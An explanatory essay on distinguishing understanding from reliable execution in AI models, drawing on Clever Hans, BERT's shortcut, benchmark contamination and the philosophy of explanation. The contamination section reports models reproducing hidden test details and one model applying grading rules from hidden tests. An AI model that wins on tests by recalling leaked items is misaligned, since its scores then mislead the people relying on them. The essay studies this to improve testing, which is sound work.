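# Testing whether AI models understand a task or only execute it reliably

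## Why correct answers do not show how they were reached

An AI system can answer every test question on a task correctly and still go wrong when the task changes slightly. Researchers ask whether such a system understands the task or only executes it reliably, and they look for tests that would give different results in the two cases. This matters in practice because companies and governments rely largely on test scores to decide what to entrust to AI systems. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Here it means grasping how the correct output of a task depends on its inputs, rules and purpose. A system shows understanding by handling changes to these, and it can understand a task to a greater or lesser degree.

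### Four ways to get every sum right

Suppose a system scores 100% on a test of two-digit addition that has a few hundred questions, such as 27 + 35, each with four answers to choose from. The system could have reached that score in at least four different ways.

A system can answer two-digit addition problems correctly by looking them up in a stored table. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so the table needs 8,100 entries, which fit in a small file. To answer 27 + 35, the system finds the entry for that pair and does no addition.

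A system can also reach correct answers through a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the tested cases but doesn't make it right. Suppose the wrong options differ from the correct total only in the last digit, so that the choices are 61, 62, 64 and 67. A system that adds only the last digits, here 7 and 5, and picks the option ending in 2 will get every such question right, even though it ignores the tens.

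Another way to add is the procedure children learn at school, which has the number ten built into it. They add the right-hand column, and if the result is ten or more, they write down what exceeds ten and carry 1. A general method of addition uses the same written steps, except that the point at which one carries depends on the number system in use.

On ordinary sums all four give identical answers. More questions of the same kind will not separate them, and neither will asking all 8,100. But suppose the numbers are now in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the place to its right. Seven and five still make twelve, but twelve is one nine and three over, so one writes 3 and carries 1, and the total is 63. The general method gives 63. The table and the school procedure both give 62, and the shortcut still goes for whatever ends in 2. Other changes pull those three apart from one another:

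| What produces the answers | Ordinary test | All options end in the same digit | Three-digit numbers | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | right | right | no entry | wrong |
| Last-digit shortcut | right | guesses | right | wrong |
| School procedure for base 10 | right | right | right | wrong |
| General method | right | right | right | right |

All four show *reliable execution*: they give correct outputs consistently on the kind of case tested, whatever produces them. *Procedural competence* is having a procedure that yields correct outputs over some range of cases, which may be narrow. The school procedure's range includes numbers of any length but not other bases. Only the general method reflects how the answer depends on the rule. Experimenters have given language models this task, including in base 9. The table would still be useful in a shop where people add only two-digit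 numbers in base 10, since it would work as well there as the general method and be easier to check.

### The horse that seemed to calculate

The best-known example of this problem is a horse named Hans. His owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him, and in 1904 visitors to a courtyard in the north of Berlin could question Hans for free. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. Asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also seemed to spell, tell the time and know the calendar. Strangers got correct answers while von Osten was away, which was strong evidence against fraud, and that September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no tricks.

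The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a controlled investigation from 13 October to 29 November 1904, with his co-worker Oskar Pfungst running the experiments. According to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911; German original 1907), they kept the questions the same and varied the conditions under which people asked them.

The experimenters first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner did not know the answer. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them, so no human present knew the total. He got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters repeated each problem, this time knowing the total, he got 29 of 31. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if he had not. In one trial, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten could not see.

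Something was therefore passing from the questioner to the horse, and the next step was to find out which sense Hans was using. With large blinders on, he answered 89% of questions correctly when he still managed to see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he certainly did not. By watching von Osten closely, Pfungst eventually saw the signal, which questioners were giving unintentionally. After posing a problem, a questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

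Pfungst then gave the signal deliberately. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Hans followed the signal in all twenty-six trials of this sort. The blinders had shown that Hans needed to see the questioner, and these trials showed that the questioner's movements determined the number of taps, whatever the right answer was. The same movements explained behavior that admirers had taken for signs of thought. Questioners leaned further forward for large numbers, and a deeper lean made Hans tap faster, which had looked like a wish to get a tedious job over with. He was occasionally off by one because the questioner's head-jerk came a fraction of a second early or late, and these errors had looked like slips in counting.

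Hans had a remarkable ability to see movements that the circus manager had missed, but he could not do arithmetic. Months of public exhibitions, with thousands of spectators, had not settled whether he could, because in nearly all of them the questioner knew the answer and stood where Hans could see them.

### Where a language model's answers come from

A language model is a program that produces text, and nobody writes its methods into it by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers give the model a very large amount of text and other material. For text, the model predicts a missing or following piece, and after each error an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model with selected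 examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer.

Checking whether an answer is correct tests only the output. A stored answer, a shortcut and a general method earn the same reward when they give the same answer, so training can produce a model that uses any of them, or a mixture.

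Many current models write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer a *prompt*, the text that a user or developer gives them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the benefit with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified it line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. But the wrong answer also came with a fluent explanation. A model's account of its steps is itself an output, so testers have to check separately whether it matches the process that produced the answer.

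Models that carry out longer jobs, such as repairing software, work inside a *harness* (or scaffold), the surrounding software that supplies prompts, memory and tools. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of such an agent scores the harness and the model together. Outputs also vary from run to run. In the guide's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Repeated runs therefore measure how reliably an agent executes a task, but they cannot show whether it understands the task, since a stored table of answers would pass every run.

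A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a grading method, used to compare models by score. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, observe that benchmark names such as "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding" imply that a good score requires understanding. Their counterexample is BERT, an early language model, on a benchmark where each item gave an argument and two statements, and the model had to pick the statement that fitted the argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. One of its statements said that grand theft auto is a felony, and the other said that it is not. BERT came close to human scores. Then a research group noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice, and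 altered the items so that it no longer did. BERT had been relying on these words, as Hans relied on the head-jerk, and its score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

### When the test is in the training data

A language model can also score well because the questions and answers were in its training text, a problem known as *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Developers copy public websites wholesale, including some that host benchmark files. Blog posts and teaching materials repeat the problems. Practice questions used in post-training resemble the test too closely, and some developers include test items on purpose.

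Software benchmarks are especially vulnerable to memorization because their tasks often come from public code, where the original repair is also public. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used software benchmarks, which contains 500 real programming problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that models from three companies could each reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the instructions did not. OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.2, supplied it, and its chain of thought referred to the later software release that introduced the parameter. OpenAI recommended a replacement benchmark but then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in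 coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's tasks are broken. Some of those tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete repair passes, so passing them does not even show that the answer was correct.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined how much leaked test items can add to a model's score. It let four base models keep writing after they answered a test question, then compared their output with the rest of the test. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out the next test questions in order, with correct answers, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. If leaked items earn no credit, its average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.2 to 68.6, and it falls from first among the four models to last. Its score without leaks could be higher than 68.6, because it might have solved some of those items unaided. Two of the other models lost less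 than two points each, so high scores do not have to come from leaks.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much remembered answers raise test scores. Singh wrote new programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the question. He then trained two versions of each of two models, showing each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Each version scored about 25%, the level of guessing, on tasks whose facts it had not seen. Seeing the facts raised the score by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and all of that gain is recall because the facts could not be inferred. Rewording the questions left the gain almost unchanged, and restructuring them still left 2.8 to 5.6 points. The sizes of these gains are specific to this set-up, in which training repeated every fact many times, and do not carry over to commercial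 models. But the results do show that rewording a question is not enough to stop a model from recalling the answer.

Changing a task so that the remembered answer becomes wrong can reveal whether a model was relying on memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a case from work by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In nearly a quarter of its attempts at a set of computer tasks, the model stated grading rules that existed only in the hidden tests, as though they were part of its instructions. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept applying the old rule, which had looked like competence on the unedited task.

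### Inputs, rules and purposes

A test score covers only the cases sampled for the test, and a system in use will meet others. Engineers call a case *out of distribution* when it differs systematically from those a system was trained or tested on, as base-9 sums differ from base-10 ones. The mechanism that produces a system's answers hardly matters within the tested range, but it determines what happens outside it, and the score doesn't show where that range ends. Mitchell and Krakauer write that how machines understand the world affects how far people can trust them to drive cars, diagnose diseases or care for the elderly. Test-writers cannot list in advance every situation that will arise on a road or in a hospital ward.

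Testers can deliberately change three parts of a task. They can alter the *inputs*, for example by using longer numbers, changing the names in a word problem, or adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt. Inputs here include everything that reaches the system, so Pfungst's blinders also count as a change of input. Testers can alter the *rules* by which inputs determine the correct output, as switching to base 9 does. Or they can alter the *purpose*, which is what the output is for. Suppose two crates weigh 27 and 35 kilograms. "About 60" is a good enough total for a rough freight quotation, but it is dangerous for deciding whether the crates may go up in a lift rated at 60 kilograms, even though the numbers and the laws of addition are the same.

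A system can go wrong by changing its answer in response to something irrelevant, or by failing to change it when the task changes. Hans's answers to sums depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, which should have made no difference. Kimi K3.1 kept applying its rule after the rule was no longer part of the task.

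## Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

A system that keeps giving the old answer after its task has changed does not seem to have understood the task. Several philosophers have developed this impression into a theory that understanding something means being able to say what would happen if it were different. Questions about how an outcome would differ under other conditions are *what-if questions*, or "w-questions" in some of the literature. The theory started as an account of scientific explanation, and its best-known version comes from the philosopher James Woodward.

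### Predicting and explaining

On Carl Hempel's account, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from a law and a statement of the circumstances. Woodward set out to replace this account, and *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) uses an example from Wesley Salmon to show what it leaves out. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant. Mr. Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not get pregnant. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. Jones still would not get pregnant if he stopped taking them, although the supposed explanation suggests otherwise.

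The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its temperature T and its amount n, with R a constant. If someone heats a gas in a rigid, sealed container, we can use the law to deduce the new pressure. We can also use it to work out what the pressure would have been at another temperature or in a larger container, and Woodward holds that this second use is what makes the law explanatory.

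Accurate prediction does not guarantee that a rule can be used in this way. Suppose changes in air pressure are the only cause of both a region's storms and the readings on a barometer there. Anyone who watches the barometer can then predict storms perfectly. But fixing its needle at "low" does not cause a storm, because the readings and the weather are linked only through air pressure.

Nailing the needle is an *intervention* because it sets one variable to a new value from outside without changing the other mechanisms. Woodward uses a drug trial to work out the exact conditions for an intervention.

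- The experimenter's action, and nothing else, must change whether a patient gets the drug.
- The claim under test must predict that this change makes a difference to recovery.
- The action must affect recovery only through the drug. A trial breaks this condition if patients learn that they are getting the treatment and recover because they feel hopeful.
- The action must not go along with some other cause of recovery, as it would if the healthier patients got the drug.

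Pfungst intervened in this sense when he asked Hans for 3 plus 4 and gave the signal to stop at 14.

In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) describe an explanation as deriving an outcome, Y = f(x), from the actual circumstances, X = x, and a relation, Y = f(X), where X can stand for several variables. For at least one other value, x′, f must give a different outcome, and that outcome must be the one that would have occurred if an intervention had set X to x′. A relation is *invariant* under an intervention if it still holds under that intervention, and its range of invariance is the set of changes under which it still holds.

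Their example of a modest explanation is a formula for a plant's height, Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where X₁ is the water the plant receives, X₂ is the fertilizer, and U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula explains something if a little more water over the season would make the plant taller by about the amount the formula gives. The formula no longer holds if the gardener pours all of the season's extra water on the plant on the last day.

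A relation that explains something has to hold when someone changes the things it relates. Holding while unrelated things change is no evidence of this, because any true statement would stay true under some changes. In Woodward's example, all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day in 1999 are dimes. This would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else in its orbit. But putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime, so being in the pocket does not explain why a coin is a dime.

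### Two students and a heavier planet

Hitchcock and Woodward compare Galileo's law of falling bodies with Newton's laws. To illustrate the comparison, suppose Ana and Ben predict how long a stone takes to fall from a tower, ignoring air resistance. Ana has memorized the formula h = 4.9t², where h is the height in meters and t is the time in seconds.

Ben starts from Newton's laws. A planet of mass M and radius R pulls a stone of mass m at its surface with a force of GMm/R², where G is a constant. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the stone accelerates at GM/R², whatever its mass. Starting from rest, it falls a distance h = ½(GM/R²)t² in time t. For the Earth, ½GM/R² is about 4.9, so Ben gets Ana's formula.

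For a tower of 19.6 meters both students say 2 seconds, and for one of 44.1 meters both say 3. An examiner could go through every tower on Earth without finding a difference between them. The examiner has to change the planet:

| A fall of 19.6 meters | Ana's answer | Ben's answer (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth as it is | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Four times the mass, same radius | 2 seconds | 1 second |
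| Same mass, twice the radius | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Four times the mass, twice the radius | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |

The planet in the bottom row is very different from Earth, but Ana gets the right answer because the effects of its extra mass and radius cancel out. The examiner learns nothing about Ana from a large change to a problem unless it also changes the correct answer.

Ben's formula assumes constant acceleration, so it gives the wrong time if the stone starts one Earth radius (about 6,400 kilometers) above the ground, where gravity is only a quarter as strong as at the surface. If Ben knows where his formula came from, he can go back to Newton's law of gravitation and allow for the weaker pull. If he memorized the formula with M and R already in it, he has the same problem as Ana, but with a more general formula.

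Ana never has to think about the planet's mass, which is a background condition for her, while Ben treats it as a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that treating another explanation's background condition as a variable is perhaps the most fundamental way an explanation can be deeper.

The economist Trygve Haavelmo had made a similar point in 1944, in a passage that Woodward quotes. Testing a car on a flat, dry road could establish very accurately how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. That relation might be all a driver needs. But Haavelmo would not advise someone who wanted to understand cars to spend time on it, because it leaves the mechanism a mystery and any change in a working part might disrupt it. Woodward adds that hills, head winds, a different fuel mixture or clean spark plugs would also disrupt it. He grants that, within its range, the pedal rule correctly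 describes how pressing the pedal changes the speed, whereas the barometer rule never correctly describes what changing the reading would do to storms. So a relation must correctly describe the effects of some changes to explain anything, and relations that meet this minimum explain to different degrees.

Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that, at a minimum, a relation should hold for all values in some neighborhood of the actual ones. They construct an equation that fails this test because it agrees with Galileo's law at a few chosen heights and at none of the heights between them. They compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. By their standard, one correct answer to a what-if question is weak evidence of understanding, and correct answers to a series of neighboring questions are much stronger evidence.

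### What a person who understands can do

Ana could copy out Newton's laws without understanding them, so an account of understanding also has to say what it is to grasp an explanation. Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire is the standard test case. A boy's house burns down, and the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring was the cause. The boy believes a reliable expert, so he seems to know why the house burned down. Pritchard denies that the boy understands why, since he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

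Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, replies that whether the boy understands depends on what he does with the information. If he only accepts it and is ready to repeat it to his friends, he does not understand. If he sees that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound, he understands a little, and the fire chief understands much more. Grimm thinks most everyday understanding is like the boy's. A cook knows that chopping onions makes the eyes water, but a chemist also knows which sulfur compounds are responsible, and can therefore predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect and that an onion without them would not.

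In the better case, the boy has an ability. Grimm (2009), in the earlier piece *Understanding*, compares it to working a lever by hand and watching what moves. Grasping a system mentally means being able to anticipate how changes in one part will lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another. Someone who sees a knee knock a café table and coffee spill can say what would have happened with a harder knock, or with none.

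Grimm later described this in terms of maps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains. The points on such a map are variables, and an arrow from one to another means that changing the first changes the second. For the falling stone, arrows would run from the planet's mass and radius to its pull, and from the pull to the time of the fall. Grimm calls these maps "mobile" because the variables have no fixed values. When one variable changes, those further along the arrows change too, and a person who understands has to be able to follow those changes. Ana's knowledge resembles a map with the mass and radius fixed at the Earth's values.

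Alison Hills calls this ability *cognitive control* and divides it into several smaller abilities. Suppose that q is the reason why p. Someone who understands why p can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can infer that p when told that q, and give q as the reason when told that p. They can also make both inferences in a similar case where the facts differ somewhat. In Hills's best-known example, a person learns from a trustworthy authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, but can't say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals raised in better conditions. The inferences about similar cases are the hardest of these abilities to fake, because someone with a good memory can recite an explanation without understanding it.

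Henk de Regt's criterion is about theories and requires less arithmetic. In the wording Grimm quotes, someone who understands a theory can recognize its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations." Ben meets this criterion if he sees at once that a heavier planet shortens the fall and that a wider one of the same mass lengthens it. A pocket calculator loaded with his formula would give exact times but would not meet it. The criterion helps testers distinguish slips in calculation from mistakes about what depends on what. De Regt has since helped draft a proposal for testing machines.

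De Regt also insists that feeling that you understand something is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski go furthest in measuring understanding by performance. On their view, someone understands a thing better the more what-if questions about it they can answer correctly, and the more varied those questions are. Ana can answer only questions about height, while Ben can also answer questions about mass and radius, and about all three changing together.

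### The argument and its weak points

Put together, these accounts yield an argument that a tester can use:

- To understand something is to grasp what depends on what in it.
- Someone who grasps that one thing depends on another can work out how changes in the second would affect the first.
- So if someone cannot work out the effects of such changes, that counts against their understanding it.

#### Is understanding always about dependence?

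Some reasons are not causes. St. Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, but his benevolence did not cause his goodness. Woodward's 2000 paper covers only causal explanation. Grimm includes non-causal reasons by treating causation as one of several kinds of dependence, and he takes some of the other kinds from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. For example, Xanthippe's widowhood depended on Socrates' death, but his death did not act on her through any physical process.

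Tests of whether a system understands a task need this wider notion because an answer usually depends on the task's rules without being caused by them. For example, 27 + 35 equals 62 in base ten, but the choice of base does not cause that answer the way a spark causes a fire.

Other philosophers think understanding consists in how a person's beliefs fit together. Grimm tests this idea with a shaman who watches the coffee spill and believes, on misleading evidence, that he willed it to happen. This belief fits his others, and he can answer what-if questions about it. He would say, for example, that the coffee would have stayed in the cup if he had not willed it to spill. Grimm grants him "subjective" understanding and reserves "objective" understanding for people whose beliefs about the world are also more or less correct. Someone therefore has to check even fluent, consistent what-if answers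 against what happens, for example by holding the table still while the shaman wills the coffee to spill.

#### Does grasping a dependence bring the ability with it?

The philosophers Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan have argued that the abilities on lists like Hills's are ordinary. Sullivan's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes it, is a red traffic light. I know that the light is red only if I would also have got the color right had it been green. Someone who takes every traffic light to be red is right about this one but doesn't know that it is red. So knowing even a simple fact involves tracking how things might have been. As Morita reports the claim, knowing a proposition already requires the abilities that Hills thinks make up understanding. Khalifa calls these abilities "especially unspecial" because scientists use them whenever they test a hypothesis and discard the explanations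 that do badly.

The dispute is over whether understanding is more than knowledge. Neither Khalifa nor Sullivan says that a person could understand something and lack the abilities, so their objection doesn't undermine the argument above and may even strengthen it. If they are right, a boy who can't say what would have happened if the wiring had been sound may not even know that the wiring caused the fire. Grimm similarly doubts whether anyone can really accept a "because" without seeing that a change in the cause would have changed the effect.

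Strevens (2024) poses a more awkward problem in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, using the example of a beginner in physics who has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, but the block moves along the slope because the slope also pushes on it, at right angles to the slope's surface. Beginners find this hard to believe because the slope doesn't seem to be doing anything. With enough practice, a student can learn to draw the arrow for this force in every exam question about slopes, and still omit or misplace it when the objects are arranged differently. Strevens holds that such a student knows the right explanation but has only a weak grasp of the force.

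Strevens holds that grasping something means being able to recognize instances of it. A person's grasp is better the more accurately they recognize instances and the wider the variety of cases in which they can do so. The physics student is accurate over a narrow range of cases. Recognizing instances faster does not improve a person's grasp. A person may use instruments but not help from others, so someone who can pick out trilobites only by reading the museum labels has no grasp of what a trilobite is.

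Strevens agrees with the other accounts up to this point, but disagrees about what a person must be able to do with a thing once they have recognized it. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can tell that 41 is prime but can do almost nothing else with the idea. Hills would say that the child would grasp the idea better if they could draw further conclusions from it. Strevens says that the child already grasps what a prime is, and that drawing conclusions belongs to later and richer forms of understanding.

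If Strevens is right, someone can grasp part of an explanation without being able to trace what follows from it. The argument still holds for understanding the explanation as a whole, which he also thinks takes more than grasping one property. But his distinction shows that a wrong answer to a what-if question can have two sources, which a well-made test would distinguish. When Ana is wrong about the heavier planet, she may not have noticed that the planet's mass affects the answer, or she may have noticed but not known how to account for it.

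#### How much does a failure show?

The conclusion is only that failure "counts against" understanding, because understanding comes in degrees and a single wrong answer may be a slip. Ana's answer about the heavier planet shows that her understanding of falling bodies doesn't extend to other planets, but she does understand part of the subject, since she can still say how a taller tower would change the time.

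The argument also works in only one direction, because a tester can infer a lack of understanding from failure but cannot infer understanding from success. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, challenges that second inference.

### Must the explanation be true?

Scientists explain many things with theories they know are false. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the space that molecules take up and the attraction between them. If understanding requires truth, it seems that nobody who relies on that law understands gases.

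In simple cases, understanding seems to require truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives Pritchard's example of a man who thinks an arsonist burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. He doesn't understand why it burned down. It is harder to say whether understanding a whole subject requires truth. Catherine Elgin points to Copernicus, who understood the planets better than earlier astronomers even though his central claim, that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle, was false. Kepler corrected the circle to an ellipse, and later physicists gave up the absolute space that both men took for granted.

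Linda Zagzebski goes further and argues that a falsehood can serve us better than the truth. The usual figure for how fast falling objects accelerate, 32 feet per second every second, ignores the pull of everything except the Earth. The full truth would be too complicated for most people to use. (In metric units this is the figure behind Ana's 4.9.)

Pritchard replies that a scientist can use the ideal gas law without believing it. She accepts it as a convenient fiction, so she has no false belief about gases. On this view, a scientist who took the law as literal fact would have a flawed understanding. Le Bihan, in *Enlightening falsehoods*, gives false models a more positive role. For her, scientific understanding includes being able to reason about the different ways a phenomenon could arise, whether or not it actually arises that way. One possibility is a world of ideal gases. Another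 is a world that follows the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. A physicist who can say how the two worlds differ understands more than one who knows only the first.

The what-if account lets us measure how useful a false model is. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, in a 25-liter container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 0.981, so an engineer could use either. If the same gas is compressed into half a liter, the ideal gas law gives 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives about 39. The van der Waals figure is more accurate because attraction between molecules has a large effect at that density. An engineer who knows that the ideal gas law fails in small containers can use it for the first case and will look for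 a better equation for the second. An engineer who thinks the law is exact will confidently give a wrong pressure for the second case. The debate over truth therefore has little effect on how to mark answers to what-if questions, but it does give testers a reason to ask whether a person or system can tell where its own model stops working.

### From phenomena to tasks

All these accounts were developed for things that happen in the world, such as fires, falling stones and the motion of planets. A task has the same structure if we treat the correct output as Y and ask what it depends on.

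Suppose an assistant, human or machine, schedules calls between London and New York. New York is usually five hours behind, so a 4 p.m. call in London is at 11 a.m. in New York. An assistant who always subtracts five hours will be right for about 48 weeks of the year. But the United States puts its clocks forward two or three weeks before Britain in spring, and back a week after Britain in autumn. In those weeks the difference is four hours, and the New Yorker turns up an hour early.

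The difference between New York time and London time depends on two variables, each city's offset from Coordinated Universal Time (the world's reference clock). New York time equals London time plus New York's offset minus London's. In winter the offsets are −5 and 0 hours, and in summer they are −4 and +1. The difference is −5 both times because both clocks have moved by an hour. Like the barometer, the rule "subtract five" works because two things normally change together, and it fails when one of them changes alone.

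An assistant could deal with the odd weeks by memorizing their dates. To tell this assistant from one who works with the offsets, a tester can ask a what-if question, such as what the time difference would be in summer if Britain stayed on winter time all year. New York would then be four hours behind all summer. The assistant who works with the offsets can figure this out, while the one who memorized the dates will keep subtracting five.

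Woodward's conditions on interventions apply to the question. The question should affect the answer only through the change in the clocks. If the tester words it so obscurely that the assistant misreads it, a wrong answer isn't evidence that the assistant misunderstands time zones, just as a recovery caused by a patient's hope isn't evidence that a drug works.

The correct output also depends on the purpose of the call. If two people need to talk, the call has to fall within both people's working hours. If one only wants to leave a recorded message, it doesn't matter that it is 3 a.m. in New York. An assistant who converts times perfectly may never have noticed that the purpose matters.

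Suppose one assistant handles any change in the clocks but never asks what a call is for, and another always asks but subtracts five hours all year. Ben clearly understood falling bodies better than Ana, because he could answer every question she could and more. But each assistant handles a change that the other doesn't, so we can't rank their understanding without deciding which changes matter more. Woodward says that in the sciences, which changes matter differs from one subject to another, and people learn it from experience. In an office that makes transatlantic calls, the clocks change every year and the purpose of a call may change every day, so both are reasonable things to test. "What if the Earth turned more slowly?" is also a valid what-if question about time zones, but a change in the length of the day isn't a reasonable thing to test there.

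Nobody can answer every what-if question. Grimm warns that if the cook must know the chemistry of onions to count as understanding why her eyes water, there is no obvious reason to stop at chemistry, and much of what people ordinarily think they understand would no longer count. Likewise, if the assistants had to cope with every possible change to the task to count as understanding it, no human scheduler would qualify either.

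## Turning what-if questions into a scored test

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that people understand something better the more what-if questions they can answer about it. If they are right, an exam could measure understanding, but someone would have to decide which questions to ask, how many, and how to mark the answers. Henk de Regt and three co-authors have proposed such an exam for both people and machines.

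### What, why and what if

For Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, how well an agent understands a phenomenon depends on how far it meets three conditions:

- It has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon.
- It can produce explanations of the phenomenon that are internally consistent and fit the evidence.
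- It can correctly infer how the phenomenon would differ under a broad range of relevant circumstances.

What-questions, such as what charge an electron has, test the first condition. Why-questions test the second, and what-if questions test the third.

One of their examples is a pendulum 5 meters long with a 2-kilogram weight, which is simple enough to show a full set of questions. A pendulum's period is the time it takes to swing across and back. For small swings without air resistance, the period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared on Earth.

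| Kind | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What is the pendulum's period? | About 4.5 seconds |
| What | What forces act on the weight? | Gravity and the pull of the string |
| Why | Why does the weight swing back from its highest point? | Gravity pulls it along its arc toward the lowest point |
| Why | Why does it take longer than a 1-meter pendulum? | At the same angle both weights gain speed equally fast, but this one has farther to go |
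| Why | Why do this pendulum and a playground swing both keep nearly the same period as they die down? | When the swing is half as wide, the pull back is half as strong, so the weight covers half the distance at half the speed |
| What if | What if the string were 20 meters long? | About 9 seconds |
| What if | What if the weight were 4 kilograms? | Still about 4.5 seconds |
| What if | What if it hung on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong? | About 11 seconds |
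| What if | What if the length and gravity both doubled? | Still about 4.5 seconds |
| What if | What if someone let it go at 60 degrees from the vertical? | About 4.8 seconds, because the formula holds only for small swings |
| What if | What if the string snapped at the top of a swing? | The weight would fall straight down |

The why-questions cover a single fact, a contrast and a resemblance, the types that Barman and colleagues distinguish. A tester can make a ready-made answer harder to find by changing what the pendulum is contrasted with. The last what-if question introduces a change that the formula doesn't cover, like Barman and colleagues' example of a spring that breaks.

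A reviewer of the original proposal suggested that what-if questions alone would be enough. The reply was that such a test would give no credit to an agent that can explain a phenomenon but can't reason about alternatives, so it could not show how close that agent had come to understanding. In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025), the philosophers de Jong and De Haro adapt the proposal to technology and use only what-if questions, such as how well a microwave would heat a frozen meal instead of a fresh one. They reason that anyone who can answer these can also answer what- and why-questions.

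That may be true of people, but a machine need not acquire the abilities in the order a student does. A pocket calculator loaded with the pendulum formula gets the first four what-if questions right but cannot answer any why-question. This possible difference in order is a better reason to keep all three levels than the one Barman and colleagues give.

The total score then depends on how much each level counts. The calculator gets 5 of the 11 questions right, since it can also give the period. A student who has memorized a textbook chapter might answer all the what- and why-questions, but only the what-if question about the heavier weight, and score 6. If what-if questions count triple, the calculator scores 13 out of 23 and the student scores 8. Barman and colleagues let the weights and pass marks depend on the context, and want experts in each field to write the questions and keep the answers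 off the internet. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no results from any model. De Regt was still working on a common measure for humans and machines when Middlebrooks (2025) interviewed him that November for *Does AI understand what it produces?*

### Why test abilities and not inner states

Barman and colleagues see no reason why understanding should need one particular mechanism. They point out that teachers use exams and exercises to find out whether students understand, without examining their brains. Critics, by contrast, often argue that language models cannot understand because they only predict the next word or because they lack the processes of human brains.

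Barman and colleagues also argue that a person who knows many facts about a phenomenon without understanding why it happens lacks the skill of using those facts, which a tester can observe. Many philosophers instead treat understanding as a form of knowledge, and so as a kind of true belief in a person's head. Barman and colleagues also object to this view because scientists get understanding from theories they know to be false, and because the standards for understanding vary between periods and disciplines.

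In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of observations and scores 83% on the test. EQUATION uses Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and scores 76%. If understanding is just performance on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling better. But if performance is only evidence of understanding, one can still prefer EQUATION, because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

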